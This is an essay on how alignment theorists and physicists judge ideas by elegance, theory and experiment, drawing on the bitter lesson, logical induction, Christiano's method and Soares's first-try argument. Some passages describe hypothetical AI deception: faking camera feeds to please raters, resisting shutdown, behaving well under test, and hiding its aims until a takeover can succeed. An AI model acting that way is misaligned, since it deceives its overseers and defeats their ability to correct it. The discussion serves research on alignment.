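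After nine hours of training, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish. It won 28, drew 72 and lost none, although it examined only 80,000 positions a second while Stockfish examined 70 million. Nearly the same program also beat the champion program at shogi, or Japanese chess. AlphaZero's designers had given it the rules of each game and a network shaped like the board, but no strategies for playing well.

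### How tests settled the matter

A hundred games is a small sample, and the two programs ran on different hardware. In August 2020, Stockfish's developers tested a version that kept the alpha-beta search and replaced only the hand-made evaluation with a small neural network. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports that in 60,000 games against the original version, the new one won 24,193 and lost 8,543.

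Chess players measure strength in Elo points. A player who scores a fraction $p$ of the available game points, with draws counting half, leads by $400\log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}$ Elo points. The network scored 63 per cent, a lead of 93 Elo points with a margin of error of about 2. AlphaZero's match gives a similar lead of 100 Elo points, but with a margin of error of about 33.

The developers made the network the default the same year. They deleted the hand-made evaluation in August 2023, when it was about 250 points weaker, according to the documentation quoted in *SF wiki exploration*. At that difference, the weaker side scores about 19 per cent. Programmers had spent years on the old evaluation, but anyone who still preferred it could check the result by running the games again.

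ImageNet served a similar purpose in computer vision, because every team's program had to label the same photographs. Shared benchmarks like these are a form of external correction, and they work best when tests are easy to run. The Stockfish chess project now tests new ideas on tens of thousands of processor cores.

However, hand-built systems often did better in early tests, even though they later lost out. If built-in knowledge helps in the short term, as Sutton says, these systems will lead on a benchmark until computers are fast enough for more general methods to overtake them. In 1995 NeuroChess, a program that judged positions with a neural network, won only 13 per cent of its games against the conventional GnuChess. A researcher who relied on that result alone would have given up on neural networks.

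Some researchers kept working on learning anyway, partly as a matter of taste. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said he had always rooted for simple basic principles and was content to be out of step with his field, perhaps for decades. His taste guided him well in choosing what to pursue, but the rest of the field had little reason to accept his view until the benchmark results changed.

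### Simple rules and complicated results

Hand-built systems appealed to researchers because they matched how people think about a problem. A chess player could read Stockfish's old list of features and recognise most of them. Sutton thinks this appeal misleads researchers. He calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and advises researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about them, including simple ways to think about symmetries.

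Yet AlphaZero's training rule is elegant too. It fits on one line and works for three different games, while Stockfish's hand-made rules worked only for chess. But the rule produces a network of millions of numbers that nobody can simply read. A physicist might compare the rule to a law of nature and the trained network to one of the law's complicated solutions.

The bitter lesson is therefore poor evidence about beauty in physics. Neither the success of a short learning rule nor the failure of tidy theories of chess shows whether the laws of nature are simple or messy.

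Sutton also overstates the case against symmetry. The networks that won in computer vision use convolution, which applies the same small filter to every part of an image. A 3-by-3-pixel filter has nine weights, while learning a separate filter for every position in a 224-by-224-pixel image would require about 450,000. Convolution needs fewer weights because it assumes that an object looks the same wherever it appears, a symmetry that people built in.

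Go has further symmetries, because rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the game. AlphaGo Zero used them. AlphaZero, which was also built to play chess, did not, because chess lacks them, but it still won 60 of 100 games of Go against a version of AlphaGo Zero. The symmetries were useful, but a program with enough computation could do without them.

### Twenty years of vision papers

Sutton chose his four cases himself, so they are open to selection bias, as is a list of beautiful theories that succeeded. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review of specialised and general models, criticises most of the debate for proceeding "by assertion and isolated demonstration".

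To look for broader evidence, Yousefi and Collins randomly sampled about 200 papers a year, from 2005 to 2024, from CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. They used three language models to score each paper's title and abstract from 0 to 10 on how much the work favoured learning over engineering, search over hand-made rules, methods that improve with more computation, general methods over specific ones, and mathematical principles over imitating the brain.

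Average scores for learning and for using more computation rose over the two decades, most steeply between 2015 and 2020, but scores for search did not rise in the same way. Papers that fitted Sutton's argument better also tended to get more citations, especially after 2014. In 2017, each extra point on the combined 50-point scale was associated with about 20 per cent more citations. But the combined score explained less than 5 per cent of the variation in citations in most years, and at most 17 per cent, in 2015.

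The study is decent evidence that the field moved in the direction Sutton describes. It cannot show that the move was right, because citations measure popularity, and a popular mistake would also be cited. No human experts checked the language models' scores. Those scores agreed fairly well on learning, with a reliability of 0.69 out of 1, but hardly at all on mathematical principles, at 0.18. The instructions given to the models also counted gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, as a form of search, which blurs the distinction between search and learning.

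A more direct test is to give both kinds of system more computation and see which improves faster. Silver and colleagues did this on a small scale by increasing the thinking time per move, and AlphaZero improved more than Stockfish.

### Where the human design went

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton's essay about a week later in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that human ingenuity had moved into designing the network's architecture and training procedure, and into collecting and labeling the data. He calls leaving this work out "sleight of hand" and wants researchers to count the total cost of a solution, including its electricity.

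Recent versions of Stockfish support his view. In 2026 its developers added "threat inputs", which help the network detect which pieces are under attack, and they credit these inputs with more accurate evaluations. In the next version they removed the redundant ones and added features for pairs of pawns, which they say made the program stronger again. Developers once decided how much each feature was worth, but the network now learns this from more than 100 billion positions, and people only suggest which features it should use.

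Researchers at Brown University (2026) agree that the bitter lesson has held in computer vision, but point out that some models that generate three-dimensional objects need fewer than a million examples. If models learn more from each of these examples, choosing data well could save a lot of computation. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) argues that scaling alone is insufficient, and that "scale is all you need" is a popular belief that goes beyond Sutton's essay. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) accepts that building a system to predict how proteins fold will require less and less knowledge of proteins, but expects such a system to keep benefiting from working only on proteins.

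*Epistemic Compression* (2026) limits the lesson to stable conditions. It argues that when the world changes after training, simple methods with expert knowledge can do better, because experts reject patterns that hold only by accident. Lucas made a related objection to economic models estimated under past policies. Brooks gives the example of a vision network that mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake, because they know stop signs are red. All four of Sutton's cases are tasks that stay much the same from year to year, so they are weak evidence about tasks that change.

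Sutton is unsure how to classify large language models. He told Patel that they use massive computation, as his lesson recommends, but also contain a great deal of human knowledge because they learn from text that people wrote. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models. When Patel suggested that language models could be the starting point for such systems, Sutton replied that starting from human knowledge need not be bad in principle but has always turned out badly in practice, perhaps because researchers become attached to it.

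The lesson can therefore fit either outcome. If language models keep improving, they can be read as a success for computation, and if something replaces them, as another attempt to build in human knowledge. The lesson is easy to apply in hindsight but less helpful for choosing between two methods that both use a lot of computation. Sutton also told Patel that it is an observation about one seventy-year period and need not hold for the next seventy years.

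### What follows for alignment theory

Alignment theorists, especially in agent foundations, often picture a capable AI system as an agent with definite goals, separate beliefs and a procedure for choosing actions. Sutton's cases are a reason to doubt that trained networks are so neatly organised, because the successful systems did not have to follow researchers' own understanding of chess or speech. Training might still produce such a structure without anyone building it in, so researchers have to examine trained models to find out whether it does.

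Alignment may need theory even though chess programming did not. Stockfish's developers don't need to understand their network, because they only want it to win games and can measure that directly. Developers who care about safety also need to know what a system will do in situations they have not tested. Suppose they run 60,000 tests and see no dangerous behaviour. At 95 per cent confidence, this rules out a rate above about 1 in 20,000 in situations like the tested ones. A system that handles a billion requests a day could still behave dangerously 50,000 times a day. The tests also set no limit on the rate in new kinds of situation, such as the system's first real chance to avoid being switched off. Understanding why a system behaves as it does might help with those, but the bitter lesson gives no reason to expect that understanding to be elegant.

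## How alignment theorists choose and judge their ideas

Some influential alignment theorists expected a good theory of intelligence to be elegant, partly because of physics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, argued for this view in blog posts in 2007 and 2008. Theorists have since given other reasons for working without experiments, such as the danger of building the systems they worry about.

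### Yudkowsky's lessons from Einstein

Einstein reportedly said that if the 1919 eclipse measurements contradicted general relativity, he would feel sorry for God, because the theory was correct. In *Einstein's Arrogance*, Yudkowsky (2007) defends this confidence. One bit of evidence halves the number of candidate hypotheses, so picking the right one out of 100 million takes about 27 bits. Someone with only 20 bits still has about 100 candidates left. Yudkowsky concludes that Einstein must already have had about 27 bits of evidence when he thought of the right equations, because it would be a strange coincidence to have just enough to think of the theory but not enough to be confident in it.

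The economist Robin Hanson replied under the post that most theorists think they have the right theory and are wrong, so Einstein may just have been lucky. Suppose evidence has narrowed the 100 million candidates to 1,000, and 1,000 theorists each pick one of these at random. The chance that at least one theorist picks the right theory is 63 per cent. A theorist who did would become famous, but would have had the same 17 or so bits of evidence as the others, and so no better reason for confidence.

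Yudkowsky's answer, in *Einstein's Speed* (2008), is that Einstein was right several times in a row, which is hard to put down to luck. He thinks Einstein studied the known laws of physics, learned what kind of law to expect, and looked for a law of gravity of that kind. For example, nobody in a closed room can tell how fast the room is moving, and Einstein wanted something similar to hold for acceleration. This is McAllister's aesthetic induction done deliberately, and it had a good chance of working because experimenters had tested the other laws. (Yudkowsky believed that Einstein used Mercury's orbit only to check his final answer, but Einstein had also tested a 1913 version of the theory against it, and that version failed.)

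Yudkowsky admired Einstein but was cautious about reasoning from little evidence. He warned that people are remembered for getting the right answer first, so the famous cases favour those who reasoned this way and happened to succeed. He advised against relying on such reasoning unless experiments are too costly or dangerous, and suggested practising on questions whose answers will become known. Alignment theorists can argue that experiments in their field are too dangerous, but they also need an equivalent of the well-tested laws that Einstein started from.

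### Probability as a law

Yudkowsky's candidate was probability theory. In *Beautiful Probability* (2008), he asks whether people should expect rationality to be simple at some level, and answers with an example from the physicist E. T. Jaynes. Two medical researchers each treat 100 patients and cure 70. One had planned to stop at 100 patients, while the other had planned to continue until the cure rate was clearly above 60 per cent. Some standard statistical tests give different results for the two studies, because the second could have stopped at a different point. By Bayes' rule, the data favour a true cure rate of 70 per cent over one of 50 per cent by

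$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.5}\right)^{70}\left(\frac{0.3}{0.5}\right)^{30} \approx 3{,}700$$

to 1 in both studies, whatever the researchers had planned.

Yudkowsky calls this a law rather than one tool among many. He compares it to the Carnot engine, an ideal heat engine that nobody can put in a car but whose efficiency limits every real engine running between the same two temperatures. He argues that any practical method of reasoning likewise works to the extent that it approximates the Bayesian calculation. He adds that "the beauty is a side effect".

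He has a good case that this is more than taste. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of rain and also a 60 per cent chance of no rain. They should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for one worth $1 if it doesn't. They would then spend $1.20 and get back only $1, whatever the weather. Avoiding such losses is a consistency constraint, and like most such constraints it leaves a great deal open. Engineers can also measure how far a real engine falls short of Carnot's limit, but it is much harder to measure how far a neural network's reasoning falls short of the ideal.

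### Logical induction

Probability theory also doesn't account for the limits on how much any real reasoner can compute. An ideal Bayesian gives probability 1 to everything that follows from what it knows, so it can't be unsure whether some remote digit of pi is a 7, even if calculating it would take centuries. MIRI's researchers wanted to know what it is reasonable to believe about such questions before anyone finishes the calculation. This was typical of their approach of looking for the parts of alignment that people could not solve even if the problem were much simpler.

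In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) define good beliefs by imagining a stock market. Each mathematical statement $\phi$ has a share worth $1 if it is true and nothing if it is false. On day $n$, the reasoner sets a price $\mathbb{P}_n(\phi)$, which is also its probability for $\phi$, and has to buy or sell at that price. Meanwhile, a slow process proves more and more statements. A trader is a program that uses each day's prices to decide what to buy and sell, and its running time may grow no faster than some fixed power of $n$.

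Let $W_n$ be the trader's net worth on day $n$, counting unproved statements as true or false in any way that fits what is already proved. The trader exploits the market if

$$W_n \ge -b \ \text{ for some fixed } b \text{ and every } n, \quad \text{but } W_n \text{ has no upper limit}.$$

The trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader can exploit it.

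Suppose the reasoner keeps pricing statements of the form "this remote digit of pi is a 7" at 5 cents. If about one in ten of these statements is true, a trader who buys every share gains an average of 5 cents per share. By starting with small bets, the trader can limit its early losses while its later profits grow without bound. A logical inductor must therefore eventually price these shares at around 10 cents, unless some fast program can predict the digits better.

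The full paper, *Logical Induction* (2016), proves that a computer program can produce such prices. The simplest case has one trader and one statement. If the trader buys at low prices and sells at high ones, and its demand changes smoothly with price, there is a price in between at which it doesn't trade. If it buys at every price, the program can charge $1, and the trader can't profit. A fixed-point theorem extends this to many statements. The program combines the traders into one "supertrader", adding more each day and limiting how much each can lose, and finds prices at which the supertrader can't profit.

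The paper's introduction lists properties that a good reasoner should have, and the researchers proved formal versions of ten of them from the one criterion. For example, a logical inductor can recognise a pattern among true statements long before anyone proves them, and it learns to trust its own later judgement. This elegance is useful because one criterion replaced a list of separate requirements and readers can check the proofs.

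However, the criterion limits only long-run behavior. A market could quote absurd prices for the first million days and still satisfy it, because a trader can make only a finite profit in that time. The program in the proof is also far too slow for practical use. The theorem concerns reasoners that meet the definition, so it can't show whether a trained AI system is one of them.

### Christiano's search for failures

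Paul Christiano, a computer scientist, starts from ways that AI systems could fail. In *My research methodology* (2021), he calls a system egregiously misaligned if it strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. He wants a training method that prevents this misalignment whatever neural networks turn out to be like, while keeping the system competitive. He proposes a method, looks for a plausible story in which it fails, and then repairs or replaces the method.

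One of Christiano's examples starts with an AI system that learns to predict what its cameras will show after any series of actions. People rate the predicted videos, and the system chooses the plan that they would rate highest. If the system understands the world better than the raters do, it may find a plan that secretly takes control of the cameras and shows a convincing fake, which can look better than any real future. Christiano did not know whether this would happen, but the story was consistent with everything he knew, so he looked for a better method.

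He next considered giving the raters AI assistants to point out what they had missed. This fails if the system knows things the assistants can't work out, such as what a computer outside the cameras' view is doing. He then considered training the system to find a model of the world that people can understand. His story of how this could fail involved a system that predicts everything by simulating atoms. That story turned out to be impossible, because a computer cannot run a detailed simulation of a world that includes the computer itself. But the problem remained when he changed the story so that the system's model was only somewhat more detailed than people are used to, or was alien to them.

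The search for failure stories works somewhat like a consistency constraint. A single failure is enough to reject a method, however elegant it is, and Christiano also rejects failure stories that contradict themselves. But a story's plausibility is partly a matter of judgement, whereas anyone can check a calculation in which W bosons seem to scatter with a probability above one. The researcher Rohin Shah asked Christiano what had finally made him look for something better than AI assistants, since people had raised much the same objection in about 2016. Christiano replied that he treats a story as plausible until something shows otherwise. He had always had a story in which the assistants failed, but until mid-2017 he thought the approach might work without too many big changes. He had also spent some of the time since then on applied work. So his general optimism seems to have affected how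 much he did about a known objection.

A method that survives the search for flaws may still be unsafe. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 per cent of proposed methods have no serious flaw and that researchers detect 90 per cent of the flawed ones. Out of 100 methods, 10 sound ones and 9 flawed ones will survive, so a survivor has a 53 per cent chance of being sound. If researchers detect only half of the flawed methods, the chance falls to 18 per cent. The search can also reject methods that would have worked, because they fail only in a worst case that may never occur.

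Christiano's best precedent is cryptography. Early cryptographers also told informal stories about how someone might learn part of a secret, and gradually turned them into exact definitions. One of these, semantic security, roughly requires that an eavesdropper with limited computing power learn nothing about a message's contents from seeing it encrypted. Once cryptographers had that definition, they could prove theorems about it. A comparable definition of egregious misalignment would make Christiano's search much closer to a real consistency constraint, but nobody has found one.

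Taste still plays a large part in choosing which methods to try. *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective* points out that the usual accounts of this approach give little detail beyond proposing solutions and finding counterexamples. In 2021 Christiano put the chance of finding a method that survives the search for counterexamples at 25 to 50 per cent, and admitted that this estimate came largely from "a soup of optimistic intuitions". One was that modern machine learning already relies on simple algorithms that look good on paper and work at scale, so he considered Sutton's bitter lesson good news. He also gave about a 50 per cent chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and only empirical work would matter.

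Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center in 2021 to do this kind of work, and left in 2024 for a US government institute. The centre now concentrates on the more mathematical problem of how to define an explanation of a neural network's behaviour precisely enough for computers to use. By 2025 it had made progress on parts of that problem but had not produced a training method that survives the search.

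### Altair's defence of working without experiments

Agent foundations continues the style of work that produced logical induction. In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair argues that the field is neither mathematics nor science. Mathematicians don't need their axioms to describe anything real, but Altair does, because he wants to understand agents in the world. Scientists observe something and look for the laws behind it. Altair thinks researchers in agent foundations already know the relevant laws, such as the mathematics of computation, and have to work out what will happen when powerful agents exist.

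Besides Turing, he cites cosmologists, who built a very precise theory of the early universe without being able to experiment on it, and nuclear physicists, who got reactors and bombs mostly right on the first try. Neither is a good precedent for doing without data. Cosmologists have measured the radiation left behind by the Big Bang, and nuclear physicists had measured how neutrons behave in uranium before they built a reactor. Even with such measurements, nuclear physicists overlooked a reaction in the American Castle Bravo test of 1954, which released about two and a half times as much energy as they had predicted.

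Turing is a better precedent, although one reader pointed out that he was working on a problem in pure logic, and that his definition of computation only later proved useful for building computers. In the long reply to Altair's post, a critic objects that Altair is assuming agency is like computation, which may be an unusually easy concept to define. The critic also asks whether a theory of agents tells us anything about people or current AI models. If it doesn't, there is little reason to trust it about the first dangerous systems, which will probably have something in common with both.

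Altair replied that he only meant he had no use for experiments yet. He constantly worries about whether his assumptions match reality, and intends to apply his theory once it makes strong claims. After a little over three years of work, he did not have such a theory and said it might take a few more. This is reasonable for someone deciding what to pursue, but it leaves his choice of definitions unchecked for now.

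Another reader compared agent foundations with Hossenfelder's criticism of string theory, arguing that both fields study things nobody can test: the Planck scale in string theory and idealised superintelligent systems in agent foundations. Altair replied that he wants a general theory of agency, which would make testable predictions about current and near-future systems. This is an important difference from string theory, because AI models are much easier to experiment on than the Planck scale. The reader asked to see such predictions. A different researcher offered one about how language models learn from examples in their prompts and said it had apparently come true.

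### The historical case for experiments

A reader who defended Altair listed ideas that came largely from thinking, including Einstein's thought experiments and Claude Shannon's information theory. The reader added that most experiments are forgotten too, so a low success rate alone is no reason to give up on theory. The long reply's author answered that most of these ideas became reliable only after scientists compared early, flawed versions with observations.

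We should expect this because a long argument has many chances to go wrong. If an argument has 20 steps and each is 95 per cent likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is about 36 per cent. An experiment halfway through can reveal a mistake before anyone builds on it. Without experiments, rival schools can refine their positions for decades with no evidence to settle which is right.

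The steam engine is a popular example of practice coming before theory, because Thomas Newcomen built his in 1712, more than a century before anyone had a proper theory of heat engines. When a reader used it against Ngo (2026), in *What just happened?*, another replied that James Watt's improved engine had depended on Joseph Black's research on heat. Watt denied that Black's theory had given him the idea. Even if Watt was wrong, Black was an experimenter, so the example still supports experiments.

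Evolution better supports Altair's claim that researchers may already have the information they need. People had known for thousands of years that offspring resemble their parents and that many die young, yet nobody fully worked out natural selection until the nineteenth century. But this delay also shows how slowly people find even a simple theory when no observation forces them towards it. Charles Darwin had also spent five years collecting specimens and observations before he found the theory.

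Some critics have also compared agent foundations with continental philosophy, especially the work of the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, who used algebraic symbols for his ideas about desire and the self. They worry that formal notation makes a loose metaphor look precise. For example, Andrew Critch started from everyday boundaries, such as the one between work and private life. He then defined boundaries using a version of a Markov blanket, a set of variables that carries all the influence between the inside and outside of a system. This definition is exact, but it's unclear whether it describes what people mean by a healthy boundary. Defenders have replied that the critics are asking for both more rigour and less formalism. Logical induction, at least, differs from Lacan's algebra because anyone who thinks its theorems are wrong can look for a mistake in the proofs.

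### Whether intelligence has a simple theory

Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, used to doubt that intelligence had a neat theory. In a 2018 essay, he argued that intelligence was less like momentum, which has a simple exact formula, than like an organism's fitness, which depends on many details of its environment. He later wrote in a comment under Altair's post that he now nearly endorses the view he had criticised, and that researchers should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics.

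When a reader of Ngo's 2026 retrospective objected that intelligence is probably too complicated for such a theory, he asked whether people before Newton would have said the same about physics. He argued that the greatest theories are so elegant that hardly anyone could have imagined them beforehand, and that a subject can look messy just because nobody understands it yet. This is a fair reason not to give up early, but his examples are all successes, and he admits that some fields have stayed messy. One of his examples, expected utility theory, is an elegant account of how people should choose, but experiments have repeatedly shown that people choose differently, and alignment researchers need to know how AI systems will actually behave.

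Funders had to make a similar judgement in 2017, when Daniel Dewey assessed MIRI's theoretical work for the foundation Open Philanthropy. In Ngo's account, Dewey thought MIRI was about the right size, mainly because its approach had won little support among AI researchers and so would not attract many newcomers. That year the foundation gave MIRI $3.75 million and OpenAI $30 million. Ngo objects that most of those AI researchers did not yet take the dangers of advanced AI seriously, whereas MIRI had for years. Neither argument tests whether MIRI's mathematics was useful, which does not depend on how popular MIRI was or whether it was right about the danger.

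The work has continued on a small scale. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo writes that an organisation called Resolution offered him a job in agent foundations and later withdrew it because of his political views. He now does this research elsewhere.

### Beauty, danger and urgency

Alignment theorists' writing about their own work suggests that beauty influences them less than it does the physicists Hossenfelder interviewed. Christiano judges methods by their worst failures, and Altair avoids experiments for mostly practical reasons, such as the danger. Yudkowsky and Ngo do expect the right theory to be elegant, and an early contributor, commenting on Ngo's retrospective, called the field an "extremely fun" branch of mathematics and philosophy with little connection to the AI systems companies are now building. Taste matters most when theorists choose definitions.

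Urgency is also a reason to pursue theory, since even a small chance of preventing a catastrophe can justify a few researchers spending their careers on it. But urgency does not make any particular theory more likely to be true. It can also be a reason against slow work, because a theory that takes twenty years to develop is of little use if dangerous systems arrive in five.

Ngo also has a reason unrelated to elegance for favoring agent foundations, which he considers the only branch of alignment that is reliably good to promote. In a sequel, *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization*, he argues that more practical kinds of alignment research helped the three leading AI companies build more powerful systems. Readers objected that a deep theory of intelligence could also speed up AI development. Ngo replied that he had some intuitions about why it would help alignment more, but agreed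 that he still had to fill this gap in his argument.

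## How much experimental feedback physics and alignment theory each get

Altair hopes to test his theory of agency on current AI models, where experiments are far cheaper and faster than in particle physics. But cheap experiments only help a field if they are done on the thing its theories describe and their results favour one theory over another.

| | Particle physics | Alignment theory |
|---|---|---|
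| Can researchers observe the target? | Particles within the LHC's range, yes; the Planck scale, about 10¹⁵ times higher, no | Current AI models, yes; more capable future systems, no |
| What does a test cost? | $10–20 billion for a proposed muon collider | From a few hundred dollars |
| How long does it take? | About 30 years for the muon collider | Days or weeks |
| How sharply does a result separate theories? | Sharply, if a theory predicts a definite mass or rate | Seldom sharply, because few theories predict a rate |
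| Does the target change? | Not as far as anyone knows | Yes, about every two months |

### The next colliders

Particle physicists may wait decades for their next large machine, while economists can score a forecast within months, and mathematicians and AI researchers can often check an idea within days. CERN's physicists want to build a Future Circular Collider in a 91-kilometre tunnel, more than three times as long as the LHC's. Wolchover reported in January 2026 that formal approval and funding would not come before 2028. The machine would start with electrons, which make cleaner collisions than protons because they have no smaller parts. Measuring these collisions very precisely might reveal heavy particles indirectly.

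By the end of the century, the same tunnel would hold a proton collider with about seven times the LHC's energy of 13.6 TeV. Someone who starts a PhD today would have retired long before then. The new collider's energy would still be more than 10¹⁴ times smaller than the Planck scale.

Physicists in the United States prefer a muon collider. Muons are elementary like electrons but about 200 times heavier, so their collisions could be clean and energetic. But they decay within microseconds, and nobody has built a machine that can accelerate and collide them in time. Developing the technology and building the collider would take about 30 years, and the physicist Maria Spiropulu told Wolchover that it has to cost between $10 billion and $20 billion. Unlike the LHC, neither project is guaranteed to make a discovery.

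Physicists can test some new ideas much more cheaply, though not ideas about what happens at the Planck scale. China plans a facility costing hundreds of millions of dollars that will, among other things, look for tau particles turning into muons or electrons. The Standard Model does not predict this, but some extensions of it do.

### What experiments on AI models cost

METR (2026) tested the abilities of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, with 10 business days of access and five tasks, but did not try to assess its alignment. Anthropic also ran an automated audit of the model's behaviour in roughly 2,000 scenarios (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*). The model costs $4 per million tokens (pieces of words) it reads and $20 per million it writes. If each scenario took 50,000 tokens of reading and 10,000 of writing,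 the audit would cost about $800 at those prices, not counting staff or the other models needed to run and grade it.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark in which AI models direct machine-learning experiments, gives more exact figures. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average and could last up to 120 hours. A run directed by a human expert cost $9,123, including the expert's pay. Researchers could buy about 35 million runs with Opus 5.5 for $10 billion, the lower estimate for the muon collider.

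These studies mostly measured what models can do, but alignment experiments use the same models and hardware. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls experimental alignment work an "unusually empowered empirical discipline". Researchers can examine a model's internal workings as well as its behaviour, and a computer runs experiments faster than a biologist can grow cells. He expects many alignment experiments to need less computing power than experiments aimed at making models more capable. Testing different ways of training a large model from scratch would be an exception.

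### How informative the results are

Alignment researchers can get results quickly, but these are often hard to interpret. Suppose a theorist says that capable systems will tend to resist being switched off, and a model does so in 3 of 1,000 trials. A supporter can say that the tendency is starting to appear, and a sceptic that it is negligible. To learn more from the experiment, they would have had to state beforehand what rates they expected. Physicists predicted the gluino's production rate in advance, but they never agreed on how much fine-tuning was too much.

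A model may also behave well because it detects that it is being tested, a problem physicists don't have with particles.

AI models also change while researchers are studying them. *Both Columns, One Vendor* (Maier, 2026) lists four versions of Claude Opus that Anthropic released between 16 April and 22 September 2026, 42 to 60 days apart. A study that takes three months will usually describe a model that its developer has already replaced. By contrast, the top quark has the same mass as when physicists found it in 1995. (Physicists do look for changes in the constants of nature, and Strassler is excited about using the decay of thorium-229 for this.) The turnover of models also helps alignment theorists, because each new model is probably more like the systems they worry about.

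Those systems may not exist yet, so researchers have to extrapolate from the ones that do. As an invented example, suppose there is an even chance that current models resemble future ones in the way that matters for some theory. If they do, current models will behave as the theory predicts exactly when the theory is true. If they don't, current models will behave that way half the time regardless. Researchers then establish beyond doubt that current models do behave as predicted. The evidence favours the theory by only

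$$\frac{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 0.5} = 3$$

to 1, and repeating the experiment a million times would not improve this. If the chance of resemblance were 90 per cent, the same result would favour the theory by 19 to 1. Once the basic result is clear, researchers would therefore learn more by finding out how behaviour changes from one generation of models to the next than by running more trials on a single model.

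### Getting it right on the first attempt

Nate Soares, who leads MIRI, argues in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* that developers will eventually have to rely on such an extrapolation without being able to correct it. When an AI system first has a real opportunity to take power, he says, its developers will be trusting a new theory of how the system thinks, and the theory has to work the first time. He compares this to making Bob the dictator of a country after a trial as mock dictator of a town. The trial shows how Bob behaves while the townspeople can still throw him out, but he may behave very differently once he commands an army.

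Carlsmith agrees that nobody can safely run the decisive test, but he points out that people often predict behaviour in situations they have not seen. Someone who knows Bob well can be confident, before handing him a butcher's knife, that he won't stab them with it. So Soares also needs to show that a real chance to gain power changes an AI's behaviour in ways that earlier evidence would not reveal.

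The computer scientist Boaz Barak gives a different reply in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, which responds to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He expects AI capability to rise continuously, which would give developers "more than one chance to get it right". Less capable systems would cause accidents first, and developers could learn from those accidents. Some researchers add that each aligned model could help align the next, slightly more capable one.

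Another of Soares's analogies fits Barak's view better than Soares's own. It is Newton's mechanics, which passed many tests but fails near the speed of light. The error grows gradually with speed. A space probe at 10 per cent of the speed of light has about 0.8 per cent more kinetic energy than Newton's formula gives. At 50 per cent the difference is 24 per cent, and at 90 per cent the true energy is more than three times Newton's figure. Engineers who launched faster and faster probes would see the error growing long before it ruined a mission.

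The analogy with Bob is harder to answer, because Bob may behave well to get the job. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* (FOOM is slang for a sudden explosion in AI capability) collects replies like Barak's and argues that they assume too much. Developers may believe that their training has aligned the current system when it has not. Defenders of Soares's argument also say that, even with small steps, people can learn only from the failures they survive. Testing in steps therefore works well for faults that show up early, but much less well for a system that hides its aims until it can succeed.

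### Shimi on unusual ways of knowing

The alignment researcher Adam Shimi compares the field's task to curing a disease that has not appeared yet. Scientists normally build a model and check its predictions, while engineers try a solution, see how it fails and improve it. Shimi thinks alignment researchers should use both approaches, but with more care than usual, because they cannot try anything on the systems that worry them. He says they also need other ways of producing knowledge, and he explains several by comparing them with theoretical computer science.

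Theorists can show that something holds for most possibilities even when nobody knows which one will occur. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that an AI system with almost any goal would have reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Alex Turner and his colleagues proved a version of this for idealised agents. In a simplified example, an agent can reach four outcomes, and three of them require it to stay on. A goal ranks these outcomes from best to worst, and in three-quarters of the possible rankings, the top outcome requires the agent to stay on.

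Shimi compares this to work on the simplex method for linear programming, which is very slow in the worst case but fast in practice. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained the difference by showing that the slow cases are so isolated that small random changes to a problem almost always avoid them. Goals that give a system no reason to stay on might be isolated in the same way. But Spielman and Teng were explaining a speed that programmers had already observed. As Shimi notes, neither Bostrom nor Turner claims to know how people will choose goals, so we cannot use their arguments to work out the probability that a real system will resist being switched off.

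A second comparison concerns Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people want once someone optimises it heavily. Critics object that people's values keep changing, so the measure has no fixed target to miss. Shimi answers as a computer scientist would, by comparing the difficulty of two problems. If a fixed target is hard to hit, a moving one should be at least as hard, just as someone who can't run 5 kilometres can't run a marathon. He accepts that people can dispute whether the moving target is harder.

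Theorists also use arguments to rule out other arguments. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and goals are largely independent, so a system could understand what people want without having it as a goal. This counters the assumption, made by many newcomers, that a sufficiently intelligent system would work out what people want and then do it. Shimi likens the thesis to results showing that certain methods of proof cannot settle whether P = NP. Both are used to rule out a line of argument, but the P = NP results are theorems, while Bostrom's thesis is an informal argument and therefore less certain.

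Shimi's account makes it easier to see where each argument could go wrong, but researchers still need proofs and observations to check whether it does.

### Carlsmith on research that people can check

Carlsmith wants AI systems to do much of the alignment research, and he thinks the prospects depend on how well people can check the results. Researchers can judge some work by a single number, such as how well a model predicts text. What he calls normal science is less clear-cut, but they can check it with experiments or with formal methods such as proofs. In conceptual research, they can only think and argue. He is especially optimistic about automating work that researchers can check with experiments or formal methods, which in his view includes most experimental alignment research.

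Carlsmith defines conceptual research by how people can check it, not by the thinking it takes. He excludes relativity, though it was a great conceptual breakthrough, because physicists could test its predictions. His definition still covers MIRI's work on logical induction, even though anyone can check the proofs, which makes sense if the main question is whether the definitions in that work are useful.

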